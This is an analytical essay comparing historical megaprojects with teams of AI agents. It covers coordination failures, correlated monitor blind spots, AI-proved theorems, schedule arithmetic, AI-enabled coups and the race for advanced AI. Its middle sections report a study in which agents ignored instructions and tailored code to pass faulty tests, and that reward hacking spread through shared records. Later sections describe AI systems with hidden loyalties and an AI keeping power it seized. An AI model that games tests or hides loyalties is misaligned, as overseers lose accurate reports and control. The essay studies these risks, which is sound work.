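The agents in these systems shared a workspace, whereas companies in a megaproject keep much of their information to themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each held private information. Losing a shared history was no longer a problem, but other failures appeared. Finding a suitable helper could depend on the wording used to describe the helper's abilities, and some useful abilities went undiscovered. The Manhattan Project similarly long overlooked the value of Philip Abelson's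 thermal diffusion. Undiscovered abilities are a problem for the matching software in Drexler's 2019 proposal, because it needs good information to make good matches.

Some agents delegated part of a job and then did not use the result, whether or not they shared a workspace. A formal interface wouldn't prevent this, because the work can arrive in the right form and still go unread.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of AI agents estimating probabilities. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, the agents criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. Korolev's deputies had kept quiet about the missing test stand partly out of fear, but this second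 team lost the correct view even though AI agents have no careers to protect. Two cases can't show how often either failure happens.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent that tailored its code to pass the faulty test anyway was cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

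The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, at least four-fifths of them copies of one general model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these copies worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. The share that cheated was 4 percent when the record contained only honest work and 94 percent when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted.

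Rejecting the cheats helped less than expected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Agents seem to have taken an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and to have learned from the code itself how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

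Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Warnings from honest agents prevented most cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. But in another experiment, where the check had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Groves's compartmentalization would have stopped both the cheats and the warnings from spreading.

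A state could also use a remedy that no human organization has, replacing its workers with fresh copies. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh copies took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 percent cheated, little more than the 32 percent in the comparison group that had seen no cheat.

Cheating also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are reliably safe. Vaid's tests also made cheating unusually tempting, since honest work could never pass them, and the first cheat was planted in most of the experiments.

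### Do separate checkers fail separately?

How much protection the critics and monitors in Drexler's architecture give depends on whether they miss the same things.

Suppose that three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Then at least 5 percent of faults will get past all of them, which is 50 times as many. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5 percent.

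Copies of one model had the same training, so they probably share many blind spots. The moves that gave Meyerson and colleagues trouble are direct evidence of this, but only for a puzzle. The researchers suggest rewording the question for each copy or using different models. Groves's separation plants had a similar weakness because they relied on the same uranium estimate.

In Vaid's study, the reviewer was a copy of the same model as the workers, and it still rejected 171 of the 172 cheats. The study therefore doesn't show that AI checkers fail together. The result supports Drexler's idea of separating roles, because the same model was much more reliable when judging the code than when trying to pass the test.

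The study does show that workers' faults are not independent, and this makes the checker's job harder. If 100 agents submit the same kind of cheat, and the reviewer misses one in 172 at random, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (171/172)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.44.

That one approval could encourage many more cheats if other agents see it. The experiment also does not show whether reviewers that see earlier approvals would start to approve cheats themselves.

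Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. NASA similarly retested components after their makers had finished with them. People could also check the work, since they probably make different mistakes from AI models. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions assume people can oversee work at human speed, and that agents may soon interact with one another more than people do.

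### A team of agents proves a conjecture

Mathematics has an unusually good way to check proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then verify every logical step. The verifying software is strictly a narrow tool, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's training or blind spots.

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. An ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians use the class group to measure how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups vary across a family of such systems.

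The new proof concerns the elements of the class group whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1. The conjecture says that the average number of these elements, including the identity, is exactly two across the number systems that come from square roots of negative numbers. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for cubes in 1971, but not for fifth powers.

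Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, found the proof. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided it and also used a second system, Aletheia 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that both systems ran on the same internal version of Gemini 4, Google's general model. Cogentic also wrote the formal version of the proof, and Lean verified the main theorem.

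General models did the creative work, and a narrow tool accepted or rejected it. This is nearly the reverse of a portfolio in which narrow tools do the specialized work and something broader combines the results.

Another recent proof gives a clearer view of how such a team can work. *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) describes how agents solved a problem in abstract algebra:

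1. A human author steered the work with short instructions.
2. One controlling agent kept the authoritative version of the proof.
3. Other agents tried separate approaches in parallel and reported their evidence, along with how far it applied. The agents wrote the detailed instructions for one another.
4. Independent reviewer agents checked each result before it became part of the proof.
5. Once the argument was complete, agents translated it into Lean.

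This combines an integrator, a parallel approach and something close to configuration control. It is also a small test of AI reviewers. During the translation into Lean, the agents had to change parts of the argument that the general AI reviewers had accepted, because Lean, a narrower checker, could not check the original steps as written. Those steps may have been vague rather than wrong.

It isn't clear how much the agents' organization contributes to their success. *High Rank and Multiplicity in Random and Perfect Profinite Groups* (2026) reports that Cogentic and two other Google systems, Aletheia and Colosseum, each found proofs of the same two theorems. If different arrangements of agents reach the same results, the strength of the models may matter more than how they are organized. A fair test would give a single agent the same problems and amount of computing, as Kim and colleagues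 did with easier tasks.

The human role is shrinking, at least in mathematics. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that in November Google Research released six papers that Cogentic had produced from problem statements without a mathematician's involvement. The agents must therefore have divided the work and combined the results themselves, which the copies in the Towers of Hanoi experiment didn't have to do.

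A proof is easier to coordinate than a megaproject in one important way. Once someone has stated the theorem correctly in Lean, the computer can check each part as soon as an agent finishes it, and parts that pass will still be correct when the agents combine them. The N1's engineers had no such guarantee. All 30 engines on the third rocket were working, but together they spun it out of control.

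## What a state could do faster, and with fewer people

AI tools would speed up some parts of a megaproject much more than others, because someone still has to build a rocket engine before firing it.

### How much of a schedule is thinking

A program's schedule divides roughly into thinking, building and testing. Thinking covers research, design, calculation and planning. Building includes the factories as well as the product, and testing means finding out whether the product works. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of the time and AI makes it s times faster, while building and testing take as long as before. The new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is

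(1 − f) + f/s.

Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split among them, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Apollo took 98 months from Kennedy's proposal to the landing. If half of that time went to thinking, and AI had made the thinking ten times faster, the program would have taken 55% as long (0.5 + 0.05), or about 54 months. Even if the thinking had been instant, building and testing would still have taken 49 months.

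Nobody has measured f for Apollo, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of the 98 months spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76 months | 74 months |
| 50% | 54 months | 49 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 25 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 10 months |

Once thinking is ten times faster, further improvement hardly matters unless f is very high.

The formula also leaves out the overlap between design and manufacturing. Apollo's engineers designed some parts while others were already in the factory, so faster thinking shortens the program only if it is on the critical path. A tool that finishes a design in a day saves the program no time if that design had eight weeks of slack.

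The time needed for building and testing isn't really fixed either. Hasty thinking could lengthen it, but better thinking could shorten it, because engineers who catch a mistake on paper don't have to rebuild anything, and a good simulation can replace some tests.

Some delays come from waiting for approval rather than from thinking, building or testing. Schriever sped up his contracts by removing most of the reviewing offices from the process. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but each office would still have to agree.

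### Half a million lines in 11 days

Software is the most favorable case, because people can design, build and test it entirely on a computer. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, his program for running code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Claude translated all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would make the translation with Claude roughly 33 times faster.

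Much of what he did would be familiar to a systems engineer:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide for the other agents.
2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. He started on the rest and stopped within minutes, because agents sharing one copy of the code were undoing one another's work. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents among four copies.
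4. At the peak about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and two others, who saw only the code and not the writer's reasoning, looked for faults.
5. Agents then fixed the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on every type of computer it supports.

The last step depended on several years of earlier human work. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they didn't have to change because they are written in a different language from both the old program and the new one. The old program also served as an exact specification for the new one. To start from a similar position, Korolev's engineers would have needed a working Moon rocket to copy and a test stand for every part of it.

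Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but mean different things. In one case, the old program performed a step inside a safety check. Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the step was removed too.

After the tests passed, Sumner's team put the new version through 11 rounds of security review and ran it on large amounts of random input before releasing it. On July 19 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found traces of the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding software and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. The project took at most 11 weeks to get from the first line of code to that point, which is still very fast. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reason to make the story sound good, but outsiders can inspect the code.

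### More ideas than anyone can test

Most science can't be done entirely on a computer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection. Some 41 percent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about a quarter had a smaller one.

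This is what the formula predicts when thinking speeds up and testing doesn't. Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saved seven hours. The survey has weaknesses, since the scientists estimated their own savings and came from online panels that may attract frequent AI users.

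Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions and models how scientific output might change if AI could do everything except physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that this would multiply output by 15 to 16 in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only by three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical tasks. In the model, wide use of current AI would multiply output by about 2 in computing and 1.4 in chemistry.

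The laboratory figure exceeds the 2.5-fold limit (1/0.4) that Amdahl's law sets when 40 percent of the work can't speed up, probably because the model holds the research budget constant. Money that a laboratory saves on thinking can pay for more experiments, so it can run more projects at once even though no single project finishes sooner. A government that wants many separate discoveries, as in the Genesis Mission, should therefore look at output, while one that wants to reach the Moon before a rival should look at duration, which AI improves less.

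In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos considers an obvious objection to this reasoning, that capable AI should also make experiments easier to choose and interpret. He agrees, but replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. His laboratory's history supports him, since its physicists in 1943 could not have measured plutonium from a reactor until a reactor had produced some, however fast they thought.

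Where no such measurement is necessary, progress can be extremely fast. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks of a certain mathematical type. Researchers broke 192 records in the table between January and October 7, 2026, across 80 of its 126 categories, though he cautions that this doesn't prove AI was responsible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up more where researchers can remove more of the bottlenecks in checking results.

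MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of history happening ten times faster, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. They don't expect real progress to speed up so evenly. Faster thinking alone could cut a program to a tenth of its length only if thinking took up at least 90 percent of the schedule. In the Manhattan Project, which had to build huge factories, the share was far lower. A state with a portfolio of AI tools should therefore expect its largest gains in software, codebreaking and planning, and much smaller ones in anything that requires a new factory.

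### Workers who objected, resigned or spied

AI tools could also reduce the number of people a program needs. A government that needs as many workers as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did also needs their cooperation, which some of the people who built the bomb withheld.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Officials polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that month, and only 23 favored using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves held it until August 1. Truman apparently had not seen it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later.

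Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He resigned after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, and his departure caused no noticeable delay. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, gave the Soviet Union information about the implosion bomb without knowing about each other. Fuchs was a committed communist. Hall later said he had worried about what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two.

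In these cases, staff were a poor check on the state. The lawful objection failed and the resignation changed nothing. Only the spies had a large effect, and they helped Stalin. Still, the archives don't show which orders leaders never gave because they expected their staff to refuse or leak them. That restraint matters most when a leader wants to do something plainly illegal.

### Power without accomplices

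*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. At present even dictators depend on other people, because soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to run the government. If AI systems could do that work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize power with very little help, even in an established democracy. The report describes three dangers:

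- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people then rely on.
- A small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of people could matter. Suppose that everyone who knows about an illegal plan has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of exposing it. If 5,000 people know, the chance that nobody does is

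0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 percent. If 50 people know, it is about 95 percent. Compartmentalization already gives leaders part of this advantage by limiting how many people know.

One reply is that coup plotters have to occupy buildings and arrest people, and they will need soldiers for this until armed forces have large numbers of reliable robots. That makes the danger less immediate, but for how long depends on how quickly armies automate, which governments control.

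A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* gives a reason for plotters to hesitate. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and can't easily have people supervise it. An AI with its own goals could keep the power it seized. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would be evidence that its makers had succeeded in controlling it.

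Fear of losing control to the AI would not deter a plotter who used only narrow tools, and those tools could not refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to assist coups and that independent experts audit them for hidden loyalties. A general model might recognize that a series of orders amounted to a coup, but a program that plans supply routes would plan them for either side. The narrowness that makes these tools attractive to people who fear an AI takeover therefore also makes them more useful to someone planning a coup.

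If a portfolio of coordinated AI tools still requires knowledgeable staff in many posts, as the Manhattan Project did, those people can refuse to do the work. The danger grows as the tools become able to do the work with fewer of them.

### A thousand targets in a day

A state has already used AI to do military work faster and with fewer people. Maven, a US military system built largely by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an Army unit using Maven in exercises matched the output of the best American targeting operation of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000.

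The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

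A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Even if 99 percent were correct, ten would be wrong. Giving each target an hour of one analyst's attention would take about 42 analysts on duty at all times. Commanders could therefore have every target checked at this pace if they kept enough analysts, but cutting staff is one of the main attractions of such a system.

This arithmetic may be unfair to Maven, because armed forces usually prepare many of their targets long before a war. If the main cause was an outdated record, officers working more slowly from it could have made the same mistake. The engineers who emptied Apollo 13's oxygen tank had plenty of time and still missed a fact about its switches. But if officers ignored warnings because strikes were coming too fast to reconsider, speed was a large part of the cause. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

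Amodei's remark shows that the company that supplied the model did not know what it had contributed to the decision, though a human may have made the final one. DeBardeleben observes that a person or institution must remain responsible for an operation's outcome even when an AI system controls the operation. That responsibility is hard to enforce when nobody outside the military can reconstruct what the system recommended and who looked at it.

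Political decisions are even harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an accelerated century in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours.

### What four years of monopoly bought

People who want a state to race for advanced AI usually assume that the winner will gain a great deal. The United States won the race for the atomic bomb and had no nuclear rival from August 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949.

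The United States gained less from its atomic monopoly than its leaders had hoped. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. It supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June it cut off the land routes to West Berlin. The United States responded by sending bombers to Britain, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the airlift of food and coal did more to save the city.

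Part of the reason is that the American arsenal was small, with 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. An atomic bomb is also too destructive for most disputes, so a threat to use one over a blocked road is hard to believe. The monopoly may have kept Stalin from going further, for example by shooting down the airlift's planes, but nobody can tell, for the same reason that nobody can tell whether Polaris worked.

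A lead in AI should give a state more leverage than a lead in the bomb did, because a government could use better AI every day, for spying, bargaining or designing weapons, without threatening to destroy a city. But a spy could copy an AI model much more easily than a uranium plant, and a rival that knows something is possible can catch up faster, as Kurchatov did with the Soviet bomb.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports similar disagreement among experts on international relations. Some fear that superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons by finding its hidden submarines or building a perfect missile defense. Others think countermeasures would defeat such efforts, or that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. A lead can be decisive only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn it into working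 equipment. If building and testing stay slow, the rival gets more time to steal, copy or respond.

### For and against a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also wanted the government to give AI suppliers the highest priority in defense purchasing, much as Eisenhower had done for Schriever's missiles. The argument is that a rival who acquired AGI first might dominate everyone else, so the United States must not wait.

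Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang oppose such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that China would respond if the United States tried to build something that could overpower it. China could steal the models, corrupt them through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers. Since the United States could do the same to China, they think each side can deter the other from seeking dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

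A serious weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while nobody has defined the point at which an ordinary AI program becomes a bid for dominance. A government could strike too early, at a harmless project, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. Groves largely kept the Manhattan Project secret from Germany and Japan, though not from the Soviet Union.

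Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the argument for racing from the inside. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and draw three conclusions from it:

- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might go to war to stop it.
- The AI would be strong enough to defeat great powers, so losing control of it would be a disaster for the state that built it. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which is also when control would be hardest.
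- Whoever controlled it would have unprecedented power at home, which would threaten the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Some invented payoffs show what this means:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
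| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one-half, so inspections that raise trust can prevent a race. If racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4q on average. That is more than 4q whatever the rival does, so trust no longer helps. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly how supporters of a race see the situation.

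Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than nobody trying. Katzke and Futerman have a good case that it isn't, if their three dangers are as large as they think. But leaders make the decision, and a leader who trusts the engineers and expects to be in control may still score winning alone as a 5. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence, so an American crash program could itself start the race.

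Inspections would have to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman expected this to be fairly easy because they thought such a project would be separate from the civilian economy. That separation looks less likely in 2026, when the strongest public models are commercial products and a company's next model might be the system inspectors are looking for.

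Katzke and Futerman also mention that several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. A state could then seek a technological lead without racing for superintelligence. Aguirre proposes much the same thing. The state's rivals would want proof that its collection of systems contained only tools. Inspectors could look for a powerful general model directing the others, but the most capable systems now in use, from Sumner's port to the teams that prove theorems, are built around such a model.
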